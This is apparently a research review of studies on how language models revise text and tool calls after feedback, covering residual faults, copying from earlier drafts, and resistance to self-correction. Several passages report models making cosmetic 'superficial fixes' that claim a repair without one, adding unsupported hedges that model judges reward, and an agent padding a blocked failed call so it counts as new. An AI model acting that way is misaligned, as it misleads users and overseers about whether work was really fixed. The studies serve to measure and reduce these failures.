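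GPT-4 could not run those tests, and the sentence was consistent with its instructions, which told it to use placeholders or invent details it lacked. But if an author pasted the sentence into a paper without running the tests, the reviewer's objection would stand and the paper would contain a false statement. D'Arcy and colleagues did not judge whether any edit was correct, so the 48% figure is a rate of echoing, not of failure. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

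Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RINI*, did judge whether the fault was gone, and used a recent model. They studied research proposals that claim to introduce something an earlier paper had already established. Their opening example is a search system that looks things up only when its confidence is low. A proposal can cite the paper that introduced this idea and still present the idea as its own in the same paragraph, so the text looks corrected but the false claim of credit remains.

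They first looked at proposals that other models had written with the earlier paper in view. Of 175 such proposals, 137 recognised that the paper was relevant, but only 61 gave it proper credit. Seventy-one proposals moved their claim of novelty to a different part of the design, but in 37 of them the same paper also covered that part.

The revision experiment tested three methods on 240 flawed proposals, each using GPT-6 Sol at a low reasoning setting. In plain revision, the model was told which contribution was in question but did not receive the earlier paper. In direct revision, it received an excerpt from the paper and a statement that the paper had established that contribution, which amounts to a critique naming the fault. The third method, RINI, used the same information as direct revision but split the work into two steps. The model first matched each claim in the proposal to a passage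 in the paper and checked whether anything the proposal still presented as new was actually new. It then made at most four local replacements.

Human annotators judged that plain revision repaired 11.7% of the proposals, direct revision 39.1% and RINI 72.2%, with each research topic weighted equally. About six in ten direct revisions therefore needed further correction, even though the message named the fault and supplied the evidence. Of the results in this report, this comes closest to a failure rate for a current model revising prose after a valid critique. Only one annotator judged each revision, and the model might have done better at a higher reasoning setting.

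The raw counts depend heavily on whether the model that wrote the proposal had seen the earlier paper.

| | Flawed proposals | Repaired by plain revision | Repaired by direct revision | Repaired by RINI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer had not seen the earlier paper | 178 | 1 | 68 | 126 |
| Writer had seen it | 62 | 30 | 26 | 46 |

The reviser needed the evidence in the top row, since it can't credit a paper it has never seen. In the bottom row, naming the fault and supplying the paper did no better than plain revision. Many of those proposals probably discussed the earlier paper already, so the reviser had the material for a correction either way. RINI's advantage in that row suggests that the hard part was checking each claim against the paper.

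Du and colleagues also had a model score the total unsupported novelty in each proposal. They compared the change in that score with the annotators' verdict on whether the proposal had scaled back the claim in question. The two agreed in 91 of 175 cases, about as often as a coin toss would. A general score like this cannot replace checking the specific claim, because a proposal could drop one false claim and add another, or tone down a different claim and keep the false one.

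*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li et al., 2026), another study of prose, found fewer faults left in place. It tested five research agents, which search the web and write long reports. A simulated user named one thing that the report lacked, and a judge model found that the revised report covered it in full in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the agent. But on average, 31% of the items that the earlier draft had covered got a lower score after the revision. The report's overall coverage fell for four of the five agents, so anyone who looked only at that score might have concluded that the agents had ignored the user.

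The type of fault probably explains much of the difference between these results. An agent can supply missing information by inserting a paragraph, but a false claim to originality may appear in the title, the introduction and the list of contributions, and the model has to find and withdraw each one. Later revisions can also undo a fix. Chen and colleagues checked whether later drafts kept the fixes that users had requested in earlier rounds. For the weakest agent on this measure, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, the share still in place fell from 90% after the first revision to 66% after the third.

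### When the judge prefers the faulty version

Many evaluations have a model pick the better of two revisions, but the judge in the planted-error study often failed to pick the only corrected one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the same tests on 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. They left out complaints that were matters of taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. The table compares how often each model fixed these problems with how often it fixed the planted errors.

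| | Without the critique | With the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The instructions for the human annotators define a "Superficial Fix" as a response that acknowledges the feedback, for instance by saying that the tone is now more formal, while the content stays the same or still falls short. This definition combines a cosmetic edit with a false claim of a fix. Annotators were asked whether the revision had addressed the feedback, and were told to answer "No" if it was a superficial fix, ignored the feedback, met only part of it, or badly damaged something else. They recorded only "Yes" or "No", so there is no count of superficial fixes.

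The next table shows what the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose when only the revision made with the critique had fixed the problem.

| | Cases | Chose the fixed version | Chose the unfixed version | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
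| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

Confident messages claiming a fix can also mislead judges, but the revisers in this study were told not to mention that the answer was a revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge favours stylistic polish, and one of their follow-up tests supports this. They had each unfixed version revised again, separately with and without the critique. In the 123 cases where only the revision with the critique fixed the problem, the judge preferred the fixed version 34.2% of the time.

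Another cause is that the judge never saw the critique. It received the conversation and the two answers, and had to notice the error by itself. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the original answers with versions that differed in little besides the planted errors, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. The 205 cases in the table are harder because the answers differ throughout and because Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix these errors unaided.

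A further test partly separates these two difficulties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the smaller model. It chose the fixed version in 87.7% of cases where it had repaired the same error without help, and in 72.2% where it had needed the critique. A model that overlooks an error while revising is therefore more likely to overlook it while judging. For the same reason, asking a model to pick the better of its own revisions is a weak safeguard against cosmetic edits.

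The real-conversation results need more caution because the researchers selected the 215 and 274 cases in the table with the automatic check, which agreed poorly with human annotators on real complaints (a kappa of 0.24). In some cases, the version labelled "fixed" may not have been fixed, or the other version may have been fixed too, so the judge may have been right to prefer the other version. The 34.0% is therefore not a reliable error rate.

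The judge's overall preferences give another reason for doubt. Across all the real cases for Gemini 3 Flash, the judge chose the revision made with the critique 32.5% of the time. The figure rose only to 34.0% in cases where, according to the check, only that revision had fixed the problem. On planted errors, the same restriction doubled the figure, from 27.2% to 54.6%. Either the judge almost never detects the fixes that real users ask for, or the check often mislabels revisions. With agreement that low, mislabelling must explain at least part of this result.

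Judges can also reward the careful phrasing that a model adds to guard against criticism. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked models to revise paragraphs from 20 published papers so that they would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30 qualifications per 100 words that nothing in the paragraph supported, such as statements that the results do not establish a conclusion. The originals had 0.04 per 100 words. When asked only to polish the text, the model added almost none.

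In another experiment, each model wrote a critical review of each paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response, without any new experiments. After one round, GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25.3% of the authors' claims and Claude Opus 5.5 1.2%. Model reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and lower scores when Liao and colleagues removed only the added qualifications. Human readers in a small study found the same rewrites harder to read.

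A qualification can repair a claim that went too far. Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers, which they needed to tell corrections from empty qualifications. They found that most of its retractions corrected overstatements, while most of the qualifications it added gave a careful reader no new information.

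## Experiments on copying from the earlier draft

A model usually revises a text with the old version still in its context, and having text in the context tends to make a model more likely to repeat it. This could produce both unchanged outputs and cosmetic edits, even when the model interprets the critique correctly. Researchers have tested the idea by measuring how much a mistake in the context raises the probability of the same mistake, and by removing earlier text to see whether the repetition stops.

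### Early work on repetition

Language models contain components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the point where the model is choosing the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more probable. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such heads make "sat on the mat" a more probable continuation.

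An induction head could interfere with revising the trial sentence. Once the model has written "cut relapses by", the head would raise the probability of "15", because "15" followed those words in the draft. Olsson and colleagues also suggest that the match can be approximate in large models. If so, "reduced relapses by" could have the same effect, and a model could reword the whole sentence but still copy the wrong figure.

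In small models, disabling the induction heads made predictions from context much worse. For large models, the evidence in that paper is mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on artificial token sequences. With their induction heads disabled, the two smaller models predicted at chance level, and the largest did better than chance but much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

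In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied why models such as GPT-2 and BART get stuck repeating a sentence under greedy decoding, even though, by their estimate, consecutive repeated sentences make up only about 0.02% of the human-written Wikitext-103 collection. They found that the more often a sentence has already appeared in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. The effect was stronger for sentences the model had found probable to begin with, and a model's own draft probably contains many of these.

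Li and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition in Repetition Out*, emphasise repetition in the training data and report that penalising it still matters with larger models and instruction tuning. Their explanation concerns where the tendency to repeat comes from, so it is compatible with induction heads being the mechanism.

In these studies, models continued a text that nobody had criticised. When a model revises a draft, the context also contains a reason not to repeat the old text, and it isn't obvious whether that reason or the tendency to copy has more influence.

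### What a recorded failure does to the next attempt

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, compared the influence of the draft with that of the critique in small agents. When an agent's tool call fails, the software running the agent usually adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. The failed call then serves as the draft, and the error message as the critique.

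Most of the tests used a simulated office with 12 tools for jobs such as looking up contacts and sending messages. A correct call might be `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`. Gumaan created a failing version by altering the correct call in a fixed way, such as replacing `name` with `contact_name`, so that every model could be tested on the same kinds of mistakes. If each model had supplied its own mistakes, the larger models would have been tested on rarer and harder ones.

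The main measure is the corrective gain, *G*:

*G* = log π(*a* | *C*) − log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*)

Here *C* is the context before the attempt, *a* is the failed call, and *o* is the error message. The first term is the log-probability of writing the failed call before the attempt, and the second is the log-probability of writing it again once the failure is in the context. If the log-probability falls from −0.22 to −2.30, the gain is 2.08, and seeing the failure has made the model less likely to repeat the call. A rise from −2.30 to −0.22 gives a gain of −2.08, which means the model has become eight times as likely to repeat it.

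The gain was negative for all six models, averaging −17.38 nats (natural-log units) per call, or −1.03 nats per token. Each token of the failed call therefore became about 2.8 times as probable on average (*e*^1.03 ≈ 2.8). Gumaan describes this as a change in the odds, but a difference between two log-probabilities strictly corresponds to a ratio of probabilities.

These factors multiply over a whole call. Suppose a call has 17 tokens, roughly the average implied by the two figures, and each has a probability of 0.3 before the attempt. The probability of the whole call is then 0.3¹⁷, or about one in 780 million. If the record of the failure raises each token's probability to 0.84, that of the whole call rises to 0.84¹⁷, or about 5%. Real calls don't shift this evenly, since a token that already has a probability of 0.9 cannot become 2.8 times as probable. But the example shows how a modest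 increase per token can make a negligible risk large enough to matter in practice.

Two other measures are easier to interpret. The first is the probability of choosing the failed call when the only options are that call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. This rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. The second is the share of items on which greedy decoding would reproduce the failed call exactly, which rose from 0% to 19%.

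The averages hide large differences between the models.

| Model | Shift towards repetition (nats) | Probability of the failed call, among four | Exact repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 23.92 | 0.14 to 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 18.62 | 0.12 to 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 13.91 | 0.01 to 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 21.50 | 0.01 to 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.41 | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0% |
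| SmolLM2 1.7B | 13.91 | 0.05 to 0.48 | 27% |

Nearly all the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, and two models made none. The shift in probability was much more consistent, going towards repetition on at least 90% of the items in every model. Qwen3 0.6B had the second-largest shift, but the failed call started from such a low probability that it never became the model's most probable output.

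With the failed call in the context, the correct call became more probable by 4.30 nats on average, but the failed call gained about 13 nats more than that, so the odds shifted toward the failed call. Copying might be expected to help the correct call somewhat, because it should raise the probability of anything that resembles the failed call, and the correct call often differs from it by a single argument.

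Gumaan repeated the experiment with short Python programs, using three of the models. Each failing version had one deliberate error, such as a reversed comparison, and the error messages came from Python itself. The total shift was much larger, 73.55 nats, because a program has many more tokens than a call. The shift per token was again about one nat.

### Separating the copying from the message

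A model could repeat a failed call because the call is in the context or because it misunderstands the error message. To separate these, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, "Call recorded", which reports neither success nor failure. This splits the total shift into two parts:

−*G* = copying part + meaning part

The copying part is the change in log-probability from the context before the attempt to the context with the call and the neutral reply. The meaning part is the further change when the error message replaces the neutral reply. If the message worked as intended, the meaning part would be negative and large enough to cancel the copying part.

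For tool calls, the copying part averaged about 14.5 nats and the meaning part about 2.8, so copying accounts for 83% of the total. The meaning part also had the wrong sign, since the error message made the failed call slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests this is because the message names the tool and the argument again. Another possible reason is that an agent has more cause to retry a step after an error than after a reply that sounds like an acknowledgement.

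With the programs, the meaning part was slightly negative, so Python's error messages did push the models away from the faulty code. But this effect was far too weak to matter. For SmolLM2 360M, it was 0.67 nats, compared with 71.02 for the copying part.

These figures depend on how neutral the neutral reply was. Gumaan recalculated the split using a message that reported success, and copying was still the larger part. Padding the neutral reply to the length of the error message raised the copying part to 16.64 nats and lowered the meaning part to 2.43, so the error message's greater length does not explain the result either.

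When the context recorded the failure differently, the results fit the same explanation. Each figure below compares the log-probability of repeating the call under the changed record with that under the usual record.

| Change to the record | Effect on repeating the call (nats) |
|---|---|
| Error message cut to a category name | −0.28 (interval includes zero) |
| Error message expanded with a hint about the correction | −0.20 (interval includes zero) |
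| Failure moved earlier in the context | −0.88 |
| Error message quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| The same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| The same call fails three times | +4.03 |
| A different wrong call recorded in its place | −13.71 |

The expanded message made no measurable difference, even though it named the argument the model should have used. A second copy of the failed call did make a difference, even when it was only quoted in the error message. The last row shows that the effect is largely specific to the call in the context, rather than a general response to having failed. The substitute call shared most of its wording with the original, so that comparison does not eliminate copying entirely.

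The models in these experiments have between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The shift shrank with size among the three SmolLM2 models, from 23.92 nats to 13.91, mainly because the copying part shrank. A line fitted through all six models would reach zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan reports the estimate mainly to warn against using it, and did not test whether the effect exists in larger models.

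Repetition rates do not show whether larger models tend to copy. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never returned an earlier draft in the word-count tests, but it could still have a strong tendency to copy that is outweighed by a stronger tendency to act on the critique. Ruling this out would require measuring the two tendencies separately, as Gumaan did. The measurement takes only a few hundred runs of the model, without generating any text, but it requires access to the token probabilities.

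### Remedies for repeated calls

If the failed call itself causes most of the repetition, removing it from the context should help more than explaining the error better. Gumaan tested this by replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong, such as a note that `find_contact` had failed because it did not recognise an argument name. This removed 76% of the shift towards repetition and reduced exact repeats under greedy decoding to zero in five of the six models and to 2% in the other. However, the log-probability of the failed call was still about 4 nats higher than before the attempt. For the programs, the same change made the failed version less probable than at the start.

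A bare note that attempt 1 had failed reduced repetition slightly more than the description with a diagnosis did, on the models that received both versions, so the content of the description was not what reduced it. A diagnosis may still help a model choose the right correction, but this test measured only whether the model would repeat the wrong one.

An instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability by just 0.07 nats, in the wrong direction, with an interval that included zero.

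Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps per task and greedy decoding. This experiment added two more remedies. The first blocks exact repeats during decoding by setting a token's probability to zero if it would complete a call that has already failed. It doesn't block earlier tokens, because the corrected call may start the same way. The second deletes the failed call and its error message, then lets the model try again.

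| What changed | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (call and error stay in the context) | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description replaces the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Software blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and blocking together | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Call and error deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |

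Deleting the failed attempt from the context produced by far the most repetition. The deletion restores the context that led to the mistake, and greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same context. Random sampling would let some retries turn out differently, so this result should not be extended to agents that sample.

Blocking clearly reduced repetition, and the description probably did too, though the interval for its effect just reached zero. Neither increased the number of solved tasks, partly because this model often failed in other ways. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting, when the task required a tool call. The instruction raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, but its effect on repetition was too uncertain to establish. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the extra successes, which need replication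 because the experiment had only 24 tasks.

A run that Gumaan prints in full shows how blocking repeats can lead to a cosmetic edit instead of a fix. The agent had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result in a file. It converted the distance, then wrote a file-saving call that the software could not parse and repeated it on every remaining step. With blocking switched on, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Every later call counted as new under exact matching, but the original fault remained.

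Gumaan also used a second count that ignores the order of a call's arguments. It matched the exact count in every condition, so the agent was not getting around the block by reordering arguments. But a call with extra arguments, like the ones in this run, still counts as new, so the 8% repeat rate makes it look as if the agent changed course more often than it did.

In the same task, replacing the call with a description did not help, and the model wrote the same faulty call five times. The task and the list of tools, which had led to that call in the first place, were still in the context. Gumaan chose this task because it had the most repeats under the usual record, so it isn't typical. But the result shows that a model can repeat an answer without copying it, by arriving at it again from the same information.

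These remedies are harder to apply to documents. A failed call is short and the agent can discard it, but most of a draft may be correct. If the whole trial sentence is deleted from the context and only a note about a wrong figure remains, the model no longer has the number of patients. Removing just the "15%" would avoid that problem, but Gumaan did not test this kind of partial deletion.

### Removing older drafts and keeping the latest

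Jiang and colleagues tested a less drastic deletion on larger models. They took series of revisions in which a model had already returned an earlier draft, and continued each one in two ways: with all the earlier drafts and feedback, or with only the task, the current draft and the current feedback. Both continuations had the same number of revisions left.

Deleting only the older turns differs from Gumaan's deletion because the model keeps the text it must revise and the feedback on it. Suppose a model writes draft A, then B, then B again. Deleting every attempt leaves only the task, the context that produced A, whereas deleting the older turns leaves the task, the latest B and the feedback on it. The model has not revised from that context before, and the context now contains one copy of B instead of two.

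The main comparison used 83 repeated drafts from Llama 3.1 8B that were too long and 120 from GLM-4 9B that were too short, all from word-count tasks and from the third revision or later. "Escape" means that the next draft differed from every earlier one.

| Effect of removing older turns | Llama 3.1 8B | GLM-4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Escape on the next revision | +42.2 points | +49.2 points |
| Next edit goes in the right direction | +32.5 points | +25.0 points |
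| Next draft is closer to the target length | +18.1 points | +24.2 points |
| A later draft repeats an earlier one | −33.7 points | −27.5 points |
| Final success | +10.8 points | +5.0 points |

The new drafts were often better, not just different, but most still failed. Llama 3.1 8B's successes rose from 9 to 18 out of 83, and GLM's from 4 to 10 out of 120. Even Llama's gain is uncertain, since its p-value in one statistical test was 0.064, just above the usual threshold for significance. These cases are also unusual for Llama, which rarely repeated a draft in the main benchmark.

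The escape results are consistent with the idea that extra copies of a draft encourage further copying, as are those of a smaller experiment with 60 of GLM's repeated drafts. The model escaped 10.0% of the time with the full history, 25.0% with the last two pairs of draft and feedback, 51.7% with the last pair, and 66.7% with only the current state. Final success never rose above 5.0%. But removing older turns also shortens the context and changes the position of everything in it, so Jiang and colleagues cannot attribute the effect to copying alone.

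Jiang and colleagues tested three other models on 868 repeated drafts from their lexical and compositional tasks, and the results were much less consistent. The table shows the change in percentage points after the older turns were removed.

| Model | Task | Drafts | Escape, all drafts | Escape, without first-revision repeats | Final success, all drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Word positions | 180 | +17.8 | +25.9 | 0.0 |
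| Gemma 2 9B | Sentence endings | 59 | −18.6 | −4.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sentence length | 45 | +33.3 | +33.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | Word positions | 179 | +2.2 | +12.7 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | Sentence endings | 32 | −25.0 | +5.6 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | Sentence length | 180 | −31.7 | +13.0 | +0.6 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | Word positions | 111 | +36.0 | +37.6 | +0.9 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | Sentence endings | 71 | −60.6 | −16.7 | −1.4 |
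| Falcon-H1 7B | Sentence length | 11 | +18.2 | +18.2 | +27.3 |

Much of the harm came from drafts that the model had repeated on its first revision. If a model writes A, receives feedback and returns A, the context contains two identical pairs of draft and feedback. Deleting the first pair leaves the task, A and the feedback on A, which is the same prompt that produced the copy. The prompts matched in all 209 first-revision cases, and in 199 of them the model returned the same text again. In these cases, deleting only the older turns fails for the same reason as Gumaan's deletion of everything.

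Without those cases, the change in escape was positive in seven of the nine rows. The other two stayed negative, so recreating an old prompt does not explain every drop. This comparison is weaker evidence than the original test because Jiang and colleagues made it after seeing the main results and it covers a different set of drafts.

Falcon-H1 7B escaped 36.0 percentage points more often on the word-position tasks, but its success rate rose by less than a point. The only large gain in success is based on just 11 drafts. Repetition therefore seems to be only one of the obstacles for these models.

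Changing a model's parameters gave even clearer evidence that reducing repetition does not necessarily improve revision. Jiang and colleagues took the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B and restored one group of layers to their state before instruction tuning. The share of series with a repeated draft fell by 38.5 percentage points, but success also fell, from 32.5% to 9.6%, and the final texts missed the target length by far more words. Restoring layers can damage many abilities at once, so this does not show that repetition was helping.

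### Replacing earlier attempts with a summary

A summary can keep the lessons of earlier attempts without their exact wording. Yen and colleagues compared runs in which the model saw its full previous attempts with otherwise matching runs in which it saw a summary instead.

| Tasks | Pairs of runs on the same task | Change in success with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (AdvancedIF) | 200 | −0.5 points |
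| Coding (MBPP Pro) | 800 | +1.8 points |
| Coding (HumanEval Pro) | 800 | +0.5 points |
| Knowledge-heavy tasks (CLBench DKR) | 180 | −6.1 points |
| Research reports (ResearchRubrics) | 180 | −7.2 points |
| Medical questions (HealthBench) | 360 | −14.4 points |

The coding result is surprising if copying from the context is a major cause of failure. The coding models included Qwen3 Coder Flash, the most frequent copier in the main runs, so removing the old code could have helped a lot. Yen and colleagues do not report how often models repeated themselves when they had only a summary. The summaries may have reduced copying without leading to correct code, as in the other experiments, or the models may have worked out the same wrong code again. The figures also average four models, so a loss for one could hide a gain for another.

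The drop on medical questions is easier to understand, because an answer must meet many requirements at once, and a model that sees only a summary has to reproduce everything its last answer got right while fixing what it got wrong. Yen and colleagues did not test that explanation, and the HealthBench figure comes from two models on 60 tasks. Still, the drop suggests a drawback to removing the draft, since copying preserves the correct parts of an answer as well as the mistakes.

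## Experiments on whether models resist correcting their own answers

The copying experiments treat a draft as text in the context, regardless of who wrote it. A model may also leave an answer unchanged, or make only cosmetic edits, because the answer is its own or because it was confident in the answer from the start. Or it may simply be unable to produce a better one.

| Hypothesis | Why the fault survives | Result that would support it |
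|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The context marks the faulty text as the model's own | The model corrects the same text more often when the context credits it to someone else |
| Confidence | The model gave the faulty answer a high probability | Corrections become rarer as that probability rises, whoever gets the credit |
| Inability | The model cannot work out the right answer | The model fails whoever wrote the draft, but succeeds when someone supplies the answer |

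These causes usually occur together. A model's own draft tends to contain the answers it found most probable, and its mistakes tend to occur where its knowledge is weakest. To separate these causes, researchers have to plant an error, change the label on a text, or give the model the correction.

### Ten rounds of feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Dongwei Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on each problem they got wrong. The feedback came in three grades. The lowest was only a statement that the answer was wrong. For the middle grade, the model that had made the mistake was given the correct answer, plus a worked solution if there was one, and wrote an explanation of its error. For the highest grade, a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the explanation from the same information. Software masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback, so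 the solving model always had to find it.

The five solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine problem sets covered mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice exams and long multiplication, including a version that applied base-16 rules to ordinary-looking numbers.

Better feedback helped a lot. With GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 competition problems and 96.5% of the GPQA science questions, 26.7 and 10.6 points more than with verdicts alone. But progress slowed after two to four rounds, and every solver fell short of its target accuracy, which is the accuracy an ideal model would reach by using all the feedback it received. Even the best solvers ended 15–25% below the target on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. No solver got above 20% on base-16 multiplication.

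To see why problems stayed unsolved, Dongwei Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the two Claude solvers' failures on four sets of problems. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of the failures to "feedback resistance", depending on the solver and the problem set, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Both solvers' figures for AIME 2024 were 100%, but that set has only 30 problems, so those figures cover few failures.

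"Resistance" is a misleading name for this category because it includes any failure to use clear and accurate feedback. A model that understands a hint but still can't solve a competition problem would look much the same as one that ignores the hint. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout is asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and picks wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. It then gets feedback to look for the crop that came first, but no fact that rules out wheat, and picks wheat again.

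Inability does not explain everything, though. A solver that knows nothing about the subject can still answer a four-option multiple-choice question within four attempts by crossing off each failed option. The models had their failed attempts in the context, yet they often kept to one or two options round after round. This could happen because the models favor answers they wrote, are confident in them, or copy them from the context.

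To measure a model's confidence, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the tokens in its first attempt at five-digit multiplication. This average had no significant correlation with the model's accuracy after feedback. A subject's familiarity, judged by Wikipedia page views, had no consistent effect, and the number of reasoning steps a problem needed had little effect. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of unusually hard questions does not explain the failures either.

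The paper goes too far in counting confidence among the causes it ruled out. A worked multiplication is full of routine tokens that a model predicts easily whether or not its result is right, so the average over all the tokens is a poor measure of its confidence in that result. Final accuracy is also an indirect measure of resistance to correction, since a model that replaces one wrong answer with another scores the same as one that keeps its original wrong answer.

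Changing how the two Llama 4 models sampled their answers helped somewhat. Raising the temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to appear, produced more varied answers but little extra accuracy. The researchers then had the model write 25 answers per round, discarded those that repeated an earlier wrong answer, and chose at random from the rest. Accuracy rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below the target. The gain on open questions is evidence that the model was able to solve at least some of the problems it had failed, because it could produce the right answer once software blocked its old ones. The gain on multiple-choice questions is weaker evidence, because ruling out failed options would improve even random guessing.

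### Showing or hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and measured its confidence by the probability it gave its choice. They then asked again, adding advice from a fictitious second model whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Unlike a person, the model could not remember its first answer when the prompt hid it.

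| How often the final answer differed from the first | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Advice favouring the other option | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All kinds of advice, first answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The bottom row is strong evidence for the authorship hypothesis. The context contained the same kind of answer, but the model no longer resisted correcting it when the prompt attributed it to another model. If the model were only copying from the context, it would have resisted equally in both cases.

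A separate test also provides evidence against the idea that Gemma simply copies its earlier answer. The researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time. However, the question was so easy that a moderate tendency to copy might have had little effect.

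Gemma also switched less often when it had assigned a higher probability to its first choice. When the first answer was hidden and an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. With a 70% accurate adviser, that threshold rose to 0.96.

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, so Gemma was giving disagreement too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses A. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should fall to

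(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

and it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes, on average. A shift that large would take the model in this example from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. With the first answer shown, the corresponding figure was 2.0, after Kumaran and colleagues adjusted for the boost in confidence that came from seeing the answer. The same model can therefore be too attached to a visible answer and too easily swayed by disagreement.

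GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see those answers. Zhuang (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, likewise reports a bias towards earlier choices. The bias depended heavily on the prompt's wording and may be weaker in larger models.

These revisions are very simple. A model that rejects one of two latitudes only has to choose the other, so an inability to revise cannot explain the results. Unlike a valid critique, the advice gave no reasons and was sometimes wrong.

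### The same error in the model's turn or the user's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in two positions. In one version, the error was in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the other, it was in the user's message. One of the simplest items asks for 1 + 1 and gives the answer as 3. Tsui tested 14 models without a reasoning mode, or with it switched off, and counted how often each reached the right answer. The blind spot compares the two rates:

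blind spot = 1 − (rate for errors in the model's own reply ÷ rate for the same errors in the user's message)

A value of 0 means that the model corrects errors in its own reply as often as the user's errors, and 1 means that it corrects only the user's. Tsui also appended "Wait" to the faulty reply before the model continued.

| Average over the 14 models | Simple questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
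|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected in own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Corrected in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Corrected in own reply after "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Blind spot from these averages | 45% | 79% | 68% |
| Blind spot from these averages after "Wait" | −5% | 10% | 19% |

Tsui calculated the blind spot for each model separately and reported an average of 64.5%, close to the figure in the table. "Wait" reduced it by 89.3% in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 64.5% to about 7%.

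The effect of the word "Wait" shows that models are able to correct many of these errors, but comparing errors in the user's message with errors in the model's own reply is poor evidence that models fail to correct errors because they wrote them. When the error is in the user's message, the model has a wrong statement to answer. When it is in the model's own reply, nobody has asked for a check, and after "The answer is 3" the reply may already look finished. Several models often wrote nothing more, which Tsui counted as a failure to correct. Even "Wait" is a much weaker prompt to reconsider than a critique that names the error, so the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models ignore critiques.

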